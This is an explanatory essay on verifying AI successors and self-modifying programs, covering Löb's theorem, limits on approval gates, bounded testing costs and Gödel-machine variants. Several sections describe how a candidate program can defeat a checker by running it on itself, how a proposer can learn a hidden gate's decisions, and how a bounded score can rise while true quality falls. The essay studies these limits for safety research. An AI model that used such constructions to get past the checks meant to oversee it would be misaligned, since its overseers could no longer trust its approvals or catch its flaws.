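# Certifying that a successor AI reasons soundly, and what it costs in computing time

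## What certifying a successor's reasoning means

Certifying a successor's reasoning means establishing, before a program hands its decisions to a more capable program, that the new program will not draw false conclusions. The successor may be separate software that the present program wrote, or the present program after a rewrite of its own code. The assurance has to come before the successor has reasoned about anything, so it must be based on the successor's design. The subject draws on mathematical logic, where Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb found limits on what a system of proofs can establish about itself, and on complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need.

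AI safety researchers took it up because people may never design a superintelligent system directly. They may instead build a generally intelligent system that goes on to create one, and then, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue, the reliability of the result depends on how well the original system reasoned about it. (Whether the result also has the right goals is a separate problem, and they treat it separately.)

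Suppose a successor supplies prime numbers to an encryption service. It releases a number only after proving that it is prime. It also proves general claims, such as that every number passing some quick test is prime, and then relies on that test alone. If either kind of claim is false, the service may encrypt messages with a number that an eavesdropper can factor.

### Theories, proofs and checkers

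The supplier writes its proofs in a theory, T: a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, sketches for mathematicians without training in logic. Its language has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and "greater than", variables, and the usual logical signs. The number 2 is SS0. The statement that z is prime looks like this:

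z > S0 ∧ ∀x ∀y (¬(x × y = z) ∨ x = S0 ∨ y = S0)

In words, z is greater than 1, and whenever two numbers multiply to z, one of them is 1. Most of the axioms are familiar laws of addition and multiplication. The subtle one is induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and it always passes from one number to the next. PA includes induction only for properties that a formula of the language can express.

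A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. With the axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three lines:

1. S0 + 0 = S0, from the first axiom.
2. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the second axiom.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, by putting line 1 into line 2.

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of such a list is an axiom or follows by a rule. It does this without using the meanings of the symbols. If the last line were S0 + S0 = SSS0, the checker would reject the list at that line.

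A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation. Consistency is the weaker property. For example, a theory whose only axiom is 0 = S0 is consistent, because a world containing a single object would satisfy it, but it is not sound, because 0 and 1 are different numbers. An inconsistent theory is useless, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every formula, so a supplier reasoning in such a theory could "prove" any number prime.

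Consistency, the weaker property, guarantees much of what the supplier needs. Suppose T contains PA and proves that 91 is prime. T also proves that 7 × 13 = 91, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore never proves that a composite number is prime. Nor can it prove "every number passing the quick test is prime" if that is false, because T could verify any counterexample by a finite calculation. Consistency does not give the same protection for claims that something exists. A consistent theory can prove that a certain search will succeed when it never will, and a successor acting on that claim would search forever.

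### Trust without prediction

A parent program cannot certify a more capable successor by working out in advance everything the successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the parent could check what the successor would do in every scenario, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor "would not in any way be smarter". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Much of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, concludes that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors "in abstract terms".

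The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good grounds to believe that its moves would aim at winning, as the reference entry *Vingean reflection* describes. In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader objects that someone could predict the exact moves by running all of Deep Blue's computations by hand. This is possible in principle, but that person would be executing Deep Blue very slowly and could not know a move sooner than the machine does. The principle is therefore about computing resources. A parent could replay a successor on a handful of inputs and might learn something from doing so, but to cover every input it would need as much computation as the successor would use on all of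 them. It seems best to read the principle as a condition on useful models of the problem rather than as a theorem.

The parent can read the supplier's code and confirm that the routine that releases numbers runs only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. This establishes a statement of the form "for every number n, if the supplier releases n, then T proves that n is prime". The parent does not know which numbers the supplier will release. Arbital describes the general rule that the successor's exact inputs, internal states and outputs may appear only as variables introduced by "for every" or "there is".

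The parent has established that T will prove each released number prime, but it still needs to establish that each number is in fact prime. The reflection principle would justify this step. It is the scheme "if T proves φ, then φ", for every sentence φ.

Real systems will probably not rely on formal proof alone, as MIRI concedes. The case for studying proofs anyway is that they were the best formal model of abstract reasoning available, and that engineers already use formal logic where they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software.

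### What a theory can prove about itself

For T to prove anything about its own proofs, its language must be able to express statements about them. Gödel coded symbols as numbers, so that formulas and whole proofs also become numbers and checking a proof becomes arithmetic. "Some number encodes a T-proof of φ" is then a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians write as □φ. The consistency of T becomes the sentence Con(T), defined as ¬□(0 = S0), which means that T does not prove that 0 equals 1.

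Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns any theory that contains a certain amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* puts it in words, such a system cannot prove its own consistency, assuming that it is consistent. In symbols:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T).

The proviso is needed because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. If a theory of this kind proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

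Chow argues that, contrary to a common reading, the theorem does not make the consistency of arithmetic unknowable. Set theory proves Con(PA) by showing that the natural numbers satisfy all of PA's axioms, and in the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved it in a system that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. Some mathematicians still had doubts. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said in 2010 that he seriously suspected an inconsistency in PA, and a year later Edward Nelson of Princeton announced one, then withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found the error. Chow also argues more generally that every consistency proof assumes something, and that a system's proof of its own consistency would hardly reassure anyone who doubted the system. I think that is right about human doubts, but a parent program already acts on what T proves and needs a justification for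 letting another program do the same.

If T is consistent, it cannot prove the reflection principle any more than it can prove Con(T). One instance of the principle is "if T proves that 0 = S0, then 0 = S0", and since T refutes 0 = S0, that instance amounts to Con(T). Other instances fail in the same way. For example, PA proves that 15 is not prime. If it also proved "if PA proves that 15 is prime, then 15 is prime", it would prove that PA never proves 15 is prime, and therefore that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it never proves 15 is prime.

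Löb's theorem says exactly which instances T can prove:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only where it already proves φ outright, and there the assurance adds nothing. The theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Form a new theory, T + ¬φ, by adding the negation of φ to T as an axiom.
2. The new theory proves ¬φ, and it still proves □φ → φ. Together these give ¬□φ: T does not prove φ.
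3. A contradiction in T + ¬φ would be a proof of φ in T, by the ordinary method of assuming the opposite, and simple arithmetic is enough to establish this link. So from "T does not prove φ" the new theory can derive that T + ¬φ is consistent. It has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) also gives a direct, twelve-line derivation of Löb's theorem. It uses a sentence that refers to its own provability and three general rules about □: whatever the system proves, it proves that it proves; provability carries over from premises to conclusions; and the system can prove these facts about itself. The derivation still works if □ means "the agent believes" instead of "provable", so Löb's theorem holds for any believer that meets the same conditions. Ahrenbach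 shows that the most common formal logic of belief then leads to belief in a contradiction. A defender of that logic can reply that its language has no self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach answers that human-like reasoners plainly can form them.

### Three guarantees

How much of this matters to the parent depends on the guarantee it is after.

Per-conclusion certification checks each claim as the supplier makes it. The supplier sends a number with a proof, and the service uses the number only after a checker has verified the proof. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a parent that reasons in T can follow an actual proof of φ without needing the reflection principle. The drawback is that the checker has to keep running for as long as the supplier does and read everything it sends. The check also confirms only that a claim follows from T's axioms, so the truth of those axioms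 remains an assumption.

Bounded certification guarantees in advance every conclusion that the supplier reaches within a stated proof length or number of steps. It is built on the finite consistency statement Con_T(n), the statement that no proof in T of n symbols or fewer reaches a contradiction. If T is consistent, it can prove Con_T(n) for each particular n, because a proof can check the finitely many strings of that length or shorter one at a time. It is harder to determine whether a proof of manageable length exists.

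General certification covers every conclusion the successor will ever reach. It is the only one of these guarantees that would let the parent hand over and switch itself off without limiting what the successor does next. It is also where Löb's theorem applies, so a parent reasoning in T cannot prove in T that a successor reasoning in T will conclude only truths. This is called the Löbian obstacle, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still describes it as a serious difficulty for agents that must prove their actions acceptable.

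### Finding, checking and undecidability

Anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can check with one multiplication that 8,051 is not prime, but finding those factors takes a search. Checking a proof is likewise easier than finding one, and the difference is much larger.

Suppose the supplier provides a proof of 1,000 symbols, in a language with 50 symbols. Even an inefficient checker, whose running time grows with the cube of the proof's length, needs on the order of a billion steps, which takes an ordinary processor a few seconds at most. If the parent has only the claim and searches for a 1,000-symbol proof by trying every string of that length, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, strings to try. A machine that tested a billion billion strings a second would test about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year.

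The checker runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, here the cube. Blind search takes exponential time. If the proof's length doubles to 2,000 symbols, the checker needs eight times as long, while the number of candidate strings goes from 50¹⁰⁰⁰ to 50²⁰⁰⁰. Mathematicians and theorem-proving programs do far better than blind search on many claims, but nobody knows a method that, for any claim and any length n, finds a proof of at most n symbols, if one exists, in time polynomial in n and the length of the claim. Such a method would settle the central open question of complexity theory by showing that P equals NP, which most specialists think unlikely.

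The checker runs in time polynomial in the length of the proof, but it may be impractically slow relative to the length of the claim, because a one-line claim can have a shortest proof too long for any computer to store. A successor much better at mathematics than its parent might well produce proofs that the parent could check in principle but would never finish reading.

Some problems are undecidable rather than merely slow, which means that no program solves them in every case, however long it runs. If T is consistent and contains PA, deciding whether T proves a given claim is one of these problems. A program can list all strings in order of length and stop when it finds a proof, but if there is no proof, it never stops. It also can't calculate when it is safe to give up, because a computable limit on the length of the shortest proof would make the search finite and the problem decidable.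 So however long a parent searches for a proof that the quick test is correct, it can't conclude from the search alone that no proof exists.

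## Why no program can pick out exactly the good successors

A parent can choose a successor without proving anything about it. It can use any procedure that ends in a decision, such as running tests, reading the code or having a second AI model review it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) covers all such procedures by representing each one as a gate. A gate is a program that takes the current program p and a proposed successor q, always halts, and outputs 1 to approve the replacement or 0 to reject it.

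A score J measures how good a program really is, and q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). J need not be computable. A gate is sound if it approves only improvements, just as a theory is sound if it proves only true statements. A gate is complete if it approves every improvement.

Their first theorem uses a very simple score J, where J(p) is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Even for this score, no gate is both sound and complete.

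### A candidate that does the opposite

The proof needs a program that can work with its own source code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that one exists. For every computable rule f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. One can build e by giving it a template with a gap. The program fills the gap with a quotation of the template, and the result is its own complete source code.

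The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose V is a sound and complete gate. Let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. For any program e, let f(e) be the program that, on input 0, runs V(p, e) and then outputs 0 if V approves and 1 if V rejects. Writing f(e) only requires pasting the text of e into a fixed template, so f is computable.
3. By the recursion theorem there is a program q that behaves as f(q) does. On input 0, q runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for.
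4. If V approves q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The gate has approved a program that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
5. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

The assumption that V always halts matters, because otherwise q could wait forever for a verdict and the contradiction would disappear.

The proof works for any score J that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. "Releases no composite numbers" is one such score. If the current supplier releases the composite 91, the troublesome candidate releases 91 if the gate approves it and the prime 97 if the gate rejects it.

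This is close to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code contains a certain instruction, which a gate can easily check.

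The difficulty remains even if a parent rejects every program that, like q, consults its own gate. Consider a supplier that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. It releases 97 after each number that is such a sum, and 91 if it finds one that is not. This supplier releases only primes exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that conjecture has been open since 1742. A sound and complete gate would have to settle it and every other question of the same form.

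Adding exceptions by hand does not help either. If a sound gate wrongly rejected only finitely many good successors, a programmer could add them to a list of approved programs and get a perfect gate, which cannot exist. So every sound gate rejects infinitely many good successors. Many of these will be trivial variants of one another, though, so the count alone doesn't measure how much a parent loses.

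### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

A parent needs only one good successor, so it does not have to judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher, which receives the code of a program that generates a list of proposals. The searcher must return an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise report that it found none. No program that always halts can do this for every list.

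The counterexample is a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are all p, the current program, with J(p) = 0. On input 0, q runs the searcher on this same list. It outputs 0 if the searcher returns q, and 1 otherwise. So if the searcher returns q, then q is not an improvement. If the searcher returns p, that is not an improvement either. And if it returns nothing, it has missed q, which now outputs 1. (The recursion theorem is what allows q to contain the code of a list that contains q.)

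Letting a gate flip coins does not avoid the problem, even though q can't compute the verdict in advance. Suppose such a gate halts however the coins fall, and its verdict on any candidate is right with probability at least 2/3. Since every run halts, there are only finitely many sequences of flips. A program without coins can run through them all, add up the exact probability of approval, and approve the candidate if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out.

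Hiding the gate's code makes an attack harder, because a proposer needs the code, or a good model of it, to construct q. But the gate still fails on q whether or not anyone can find it, and a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its past ones. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because it is no longer just a program, but they don't guarantee that the person's judgement is reliable either.

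Moser and colleagues claim no new techniques, and they describe the theorem about gates as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They say they add an explicit candidate that exploits the gate, the result about searching, and an account of the restrictions under which guarantees become possible again. The explicit candidate is a modest addition, since a well-known proof of Rice's theorem already uses the recursion theorem in this way. The search result adds more, because Rice's theorem is about classifying all programs, not finding one good program in a list. The paper is accompanied by a version of its three main theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

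The same obstacle affects guarantees about later generations. In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the property "will still be safe after the next self-modification" and concludes that no algorithm can decide it for every system. That seems right, but he also makes the much stronger claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all systems, but it does not rule out certificates for particular ones. For example, a supplier could keep rewriting its method of finding primes while a fixed checker, which it cannot modify, tests every number before release. The supplier's behaviour would change with each rewrite, but it would never release a composite. Gumbau Mezquita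 counts such safeguards as a sacrifice of generality, but many parents could accept that sacrifice.

### What a more modest gate can do

A gate can be sound by rejecting every successor or complete by approving every one, but the theorems show that no gate can be both. If the main concern is avoiding false conclusions, the better choice is a sound gate, even though it will reject some good successors.

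One such gate, based on the supplier with a fixed checker, approves a program only if its code has a prescribed form in which every number passes through the checker before output. This is a property of the program's text, so the gate can decide whether it holds. However, the gate will also reject reliable suppliers that are written differently. Another option is to require a proof of improvement, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does.

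Alternatively, the parent can keep both properties and lower its standard of what counts as good. Moser and colleagues fix a step limit T and a number of proposals B, and replace J with a bounded score J_T, which counts only what a program outputs within T steps. The searcher runs the current program and each of the B proposals for at most T steps, and returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than the current program. If it also limits how long it waits for each proposal, it always halts. Any program it returns improves the bounded score, and it returns one whenever the B proposals arrive in time and include such an improvement.

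The self-referential candidate q is no longer a problem. To do the opposite of the verdict, q would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search simulates candidates for up to T steps each and takes more than T steps in total, so q cannot finish within T steps. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it. The searcher can calculate new limits for each case, as long as it fixes them before the search starts.

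With several test inputs, the work is at most

number of proposals × number of inputs × steps per run.

Testing 100 proposals on 1,000 inputs each, at 10⁹ steps per run, takes 10² × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁴ steps. A processor that simulates a billion steps a second would need 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, and a thousand such processors would finish in under two minutes. This is feasible, but it tests the proposals only on the thousand inputs that somebody chose.

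Suppose the parent checks every 40-bit input, which is five characters of ordinary text. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², such inputs, so the number of runs grows by a factor of about 10⁹. The total is now about 1.1 × 10²³ steps, which would take the single processor three and a half million years, and each additional bit doubles that time.

Evaluating a successor's interactions with its surroundings also takes a lot of computing time, for the same reason. If the successor acts for 20 rounds and its surroundings can respond in 10 ways each time, there can be 10²⁰ histories to evaluate. Moser and colleagues show that exhaustive evaluation still works in principle if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, the rewards and probabilities are computable fractions, and each move has a step limit.

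### A rising score and a worse program

Exhaustive checking guarantees an improvement only as measured by the bounded score. Moser and colleagues use a simple chain of programs to show that the bounded score and the true score can move in opposite directions over repeated replacements.

Take six tasks, for each of which the right output is 1. The first program gets all six right, but always just after the time limit. Each replacement makes one more task fast and gets one more task wrong:

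| Program | Fast and right | Slow but right | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score approves every step. With 2k tasks instead of six, k replacements raise the bounded score from 0 to k and halve the true score. No successor in the chain refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

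The damage in this example is limited. Any task that a program completes in time also counts towards its true score, so the true score can never be lower than the bounded one. From a bounded score of 3, a parent can conclude that the program gets at least three tasks right.

This protection disappears for properties like "never releases a composite number" or "never draws a false conclusion". A supplier can behave perfectly for T steps and release 91 (7 × 13) at the next one, so any error in a bounded test overestimates the supplier's safety. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger budget, which would expose the loss in their chain. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

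### Accurate, trusted and as good as a person

A similar self-referential program leads Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, to a conclusion about people and AI systems. They consider a system that may answer a question or abstain, and define three terms:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. Abstaining is always allowed.
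- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate. Their reasons, and whether they are right, make no difference.
- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system solves that problem with some probability above zero.

Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in these senses.

The simplest case is a system A that judges whether programs halt, always halts itself, and uses no randomness. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code, then loops forever if A outputs "always halts" and stops otherwise. If A is accurate, it can't output "always halts" for G, because G would then loop. So A outputs something else, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate therefore has a short proof that G halts, but A can't give that answer.

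The person's advantage comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate, meaning that if A outputs that a program halts, it does halt. This is the reflection principle again, applied to A by somebody else. A person who does not trust A has no proof about G. A second program that assumed A's accuracy could also prove that G halts, so the theorem separates what A can prove from what any person or program that assumes A is accurate can prove. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the arguments of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematical insight exceeds that of any machine. They also note that extending A to handle G only produces a new system with its own version of G.

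The definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that one contrived program is enough to disqualify a system that outperforms people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the system judging them may stop being contrived once AI systems are used for everything. The theorem implies that a parent that trusts its successor can prove at least one thing the successor can't. The parent can still hand over to it, since the successor may be far better at everything that matters.

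The problem remains even if A only has to be roughly accurate. Suppose A answers "halts" with some frequency, and whenever this frequency is above zero, it must be within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A on itself many times, estimates the frequency, and then does the opposite. If A meets this looser standard and always halts, the constructed program halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it.

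Another version of the theorem concerns whether a program halts within T steps, and so how much computing time bounded checking takes. Let H be a program that runs the checker A on the question of whether H halts within T steps, stops if A outputs "does not halt in time", and loops forever otherwise. If A gave that answer with a few steps to spare, H would stop before the limit and A would be wrong. So an accurate A has to abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps, although a person who trusts A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that H does not halt in time. No accurate checker can therefore answer for every program in far fewer than T steps. A different checker might settle H quickly, but the same construction gives a program that it can't settle quickly.

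### Verifying neural networks

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and a network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so questions about it are often decidable but slow to answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case as the network grows. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Each unit therefore has two cases, so a network of n units can require 2ⁿ cases, and the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the study had 300 units each. The method still proved several properties of them, because it could work without splitting most units into cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen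 and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's contest between such verification tools. Three tools settled all 186 questions about those aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The best tool also settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 38 of 60 in a set weighted towards hard cases on smaller networks. Many of the questions are narrow, such as whether any slight change to one particular image would alter its label. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. In the longer term, the organisers aim to make tools supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

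## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

A gate that requires a proof of improvement needs axioms and a way to find proofs. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out both in detail in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He revised the paper several times, most recently in December 2006.

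The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning or problem-solving method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are useful. In the prime supplier, the first program would find and release numbers while the second looked for better ways to do this.

The proofs start from axioms about the machine's own situation:

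- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
- **Rewards and costs:** which inputs count as reward, and what each action or computation costs.
- **Environment:** whatever the designer assumes about how the world responds. This can be as weak as "the responses follow some computable probability distribution".
- **Initial state:** the contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own source code.
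- **Utility:** what the machine should maximise, normally its expected total reward over the rest of its life.
- **Mathematics:** the usual rules of arithmetic, logic and probability.

The recursion theorem allows a program to contain a full description of itself. The machine can also turn observations into theorems. One instruction reads part of the memory and adds a line to the proof stating what that part contained at that moment. Proofs can therefore use data from the environment and the output of a program that the machine has just run.

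The searcher looks for proofs by trying out short programs that write them. Schmidhuber calls these programs proof techniques. A technique can add a line to a proof only through a few special instructions, such as one that copies in an axiom and one that applies an inference rule to earlier lines. As a result, no technique can produce an invalid proof.

### The target theorem and the switch

A proof technique also writes a candidate program that would take control of the machine. The machine switches to this program only if the technique proves a target theorem, which has the form

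u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

Here u is the expected utility from t₁ onwards. The right-hand side is the value of letting the present software keep running, including its search for other rewrites. Once a technique has proved the theorem, the machine checks that there is still time before t₁, waits until t₁ and hands control to the new program, which may then overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

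Suppose the supplier earns one unit per prime, has 100 hours left and releases 10 primes an hour. The searcher finds a rewrite that would release 12 an hour but delete the searcher, earning 1,200 in total. If the searcher would otherwise find a method for releasing 20 an hour after one more hour, continuing without the rewrite is worth 10 + 99 × 20 = 1,990, so the target theorem is false. A version of the rewrite that leaves the searcher running at the same speed is worth 12 + 99 × 20 = 1,992, so the theorem is true for that version.

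Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent and can express the utility function, any switch the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. Waiting already includes every rewrite the searcher would find later, so a better one would have raised the value of waiting. In *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, Schmidhuber adds that this holds even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. But "globally optimal" is relative to the initial searcher, because a better rewrite that it would never find doesn't affect the comparison.

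The target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life and does not restrict the successor's design. But it certifies expected utility, so it rules out false conclusions only to the extent that they would make switching a bad choice.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem needs the axioms to be true, including those about the environment and the hardware, and not merely consistent. Suppose the supplier has an axiom that customers pay double for primes ending in 7, when they actually pay nothing extra. Its axioms can still be consistent, but it may prove that it should spend its time looking for such primes, and earn less as a result. Real hardware makes occasional errors, and Schmidhuber suggests that a version whose theorems hold only with a stated probability may be the most realistic.

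The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. It won't make a rewrite whose usefulness it cannot prove, either because no proof exists or because the proof needs more time or memory than it has. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove a target theorem. Schmidhuber is not much troubled by this because, he says, if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since engineers regularly adopt methods that have done well in tests without proving anything about them. He could reply that the machine can also use test results, by proving that a rewrite raises expected utility given the data. But somebody would first have to supply a probabilistic model of the environment precise enough for such a proof.

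### The cost of the search

The initial searcher assigns each proof technique w a probability P(w) and divides its time accordingly. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique that is l instructions long can have P(w) = K⁻ˡ. The search runs in phases, and phase i runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps each. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most about 2ⁱ steps. If a technique needs f steps to write its proof, the total search time is at most proportional to f / P(w).

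In a language with 16 instructions, a technique 10 instructions long has probability 16⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps to write the proof, the search first gives it that many in phase 50. By the end of that phase the search may have used 2⁵¹, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁵, steps, which takes 26 days at a billion steps a second. Each additional instruction multiplies the time by 16, so a technique of 12 instructions could take 18 years, and one of 15 about 75,000 years.

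This can still be much faster than trying every possible proof, because a short technique can generate a long proof, for example by looping through thousands of cases. Schmidhuber also proves that the search has the optimal order of complexity, meaning that as problems get harder, it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best fixed technique. But that factor depends on 1/P(w), which is about a trillion in the example. He criticises earlier universal search methods for having enormous hidden constants of the same kind, and argues that a Gödel machine can escape them by rewriting its searcher. But the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite. He leaves open which theorems a designer should supply at the start to speed up its search.

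### Replacing the proof searcher

A faster proof searcher would speed up every later improvement, but its usefulness is especially hard to prove. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a simplified agent with a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If the default is to keep choosing this way, the agent is essentially a Gödel machine, and Fallenstein and Soares conclude that such proofs become very hard to obtain.

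Suppose the supplier considers a new searcher that tries the techniques in a better order. This searcher will make further rewrites whenever it proves a target theorem. To show that those rewrites will be good, the supplier needs the reflection principle for its own axioms, which Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in general.

Even if a new searcher does the same thing as the old one, only faster, the natural proof that it is an improvement relies on reflection, because finding rewrites sooner is an advantage only if the rewrites are good. Schmidhuber, by contrast, thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worthwhile.

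Some proofs avoid the difficulty. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. If the machine can prove that nothing earns more than pressing the lever, it does not need to predict what either searcher would do later.

None of this contradicts the optimality theorem, which covers only the switches the machine makes. Schmidhuber is right that a proof of a target theorem takes all later self-modifications into account. But there may be no such proof, and then the machine keeps its old searcher and stays slow.

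### Benchmark scores instead of proofs

Several recent systems borrow the name but use tests in place of proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the idea to coding agents, which use a language model to write software and can therefore edit their own code. The system tests new versions on programming tasks and is more likely to modify high scorers next. It keeps an archive of versions and develops several lines in parallel, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes. Its developers reported that its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from GitHub.

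A benchmark score shows how many of the chosen tasks an agent solved. It doesn't guarantee anything about other tasks or about the agent's later rewrites. Picking the highest scorer out of many versions also tends to exaggerate the improvement, because some versions score well by luck.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber (2026), try to predict which agents will have good descendants by pooling each agent's test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 26 of 40. A scores higher on its own, but the pooled pass rate is 32% for A and 60% for B, so the system will usually modify B next. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation (weighted by the number of tests) between the pooled measure and the best score among an agent's descendants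 was 0.778. It was 0.285 for the Darwin machine's measure.

They also prove that a program given the true expected score of the best agent in each line could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every modification uses one unit of it. The actual system has only an estimate from past tests, so the Gödel machine's optimality guarantee does not apply to it.

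Both systems started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks. The Huxley machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, but the Huxley machine used less than half the computing time, 517 CPU-hours against 1,231. A longer run produced an agent that Wang and colleagues then tested on 207 tasks outside its training benchmark. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent that used the same language model. The gain over the ancestor suggests that the changes were useful beyond the original tasks, but the lead over the human-designed agent was only one task.

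### A statistical test with an error budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit δ on the probability that a system ever adopts a change that does not improve a fixed score, over a whole series of rewrites. The system freezes each proposed version and compares it with the current one on fresh test cases. It adopts the proposed version only if the result passes a statistical test. The kth test has at most an αₖ chance of approving a change that is not an improvement.

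One way to divide the budget is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so with probability at least 95%, every change the system adopts is a real improvement in the chosen score. Rejected candidates also use up their share of the budget, and the system must set that share aside before it sees any results.

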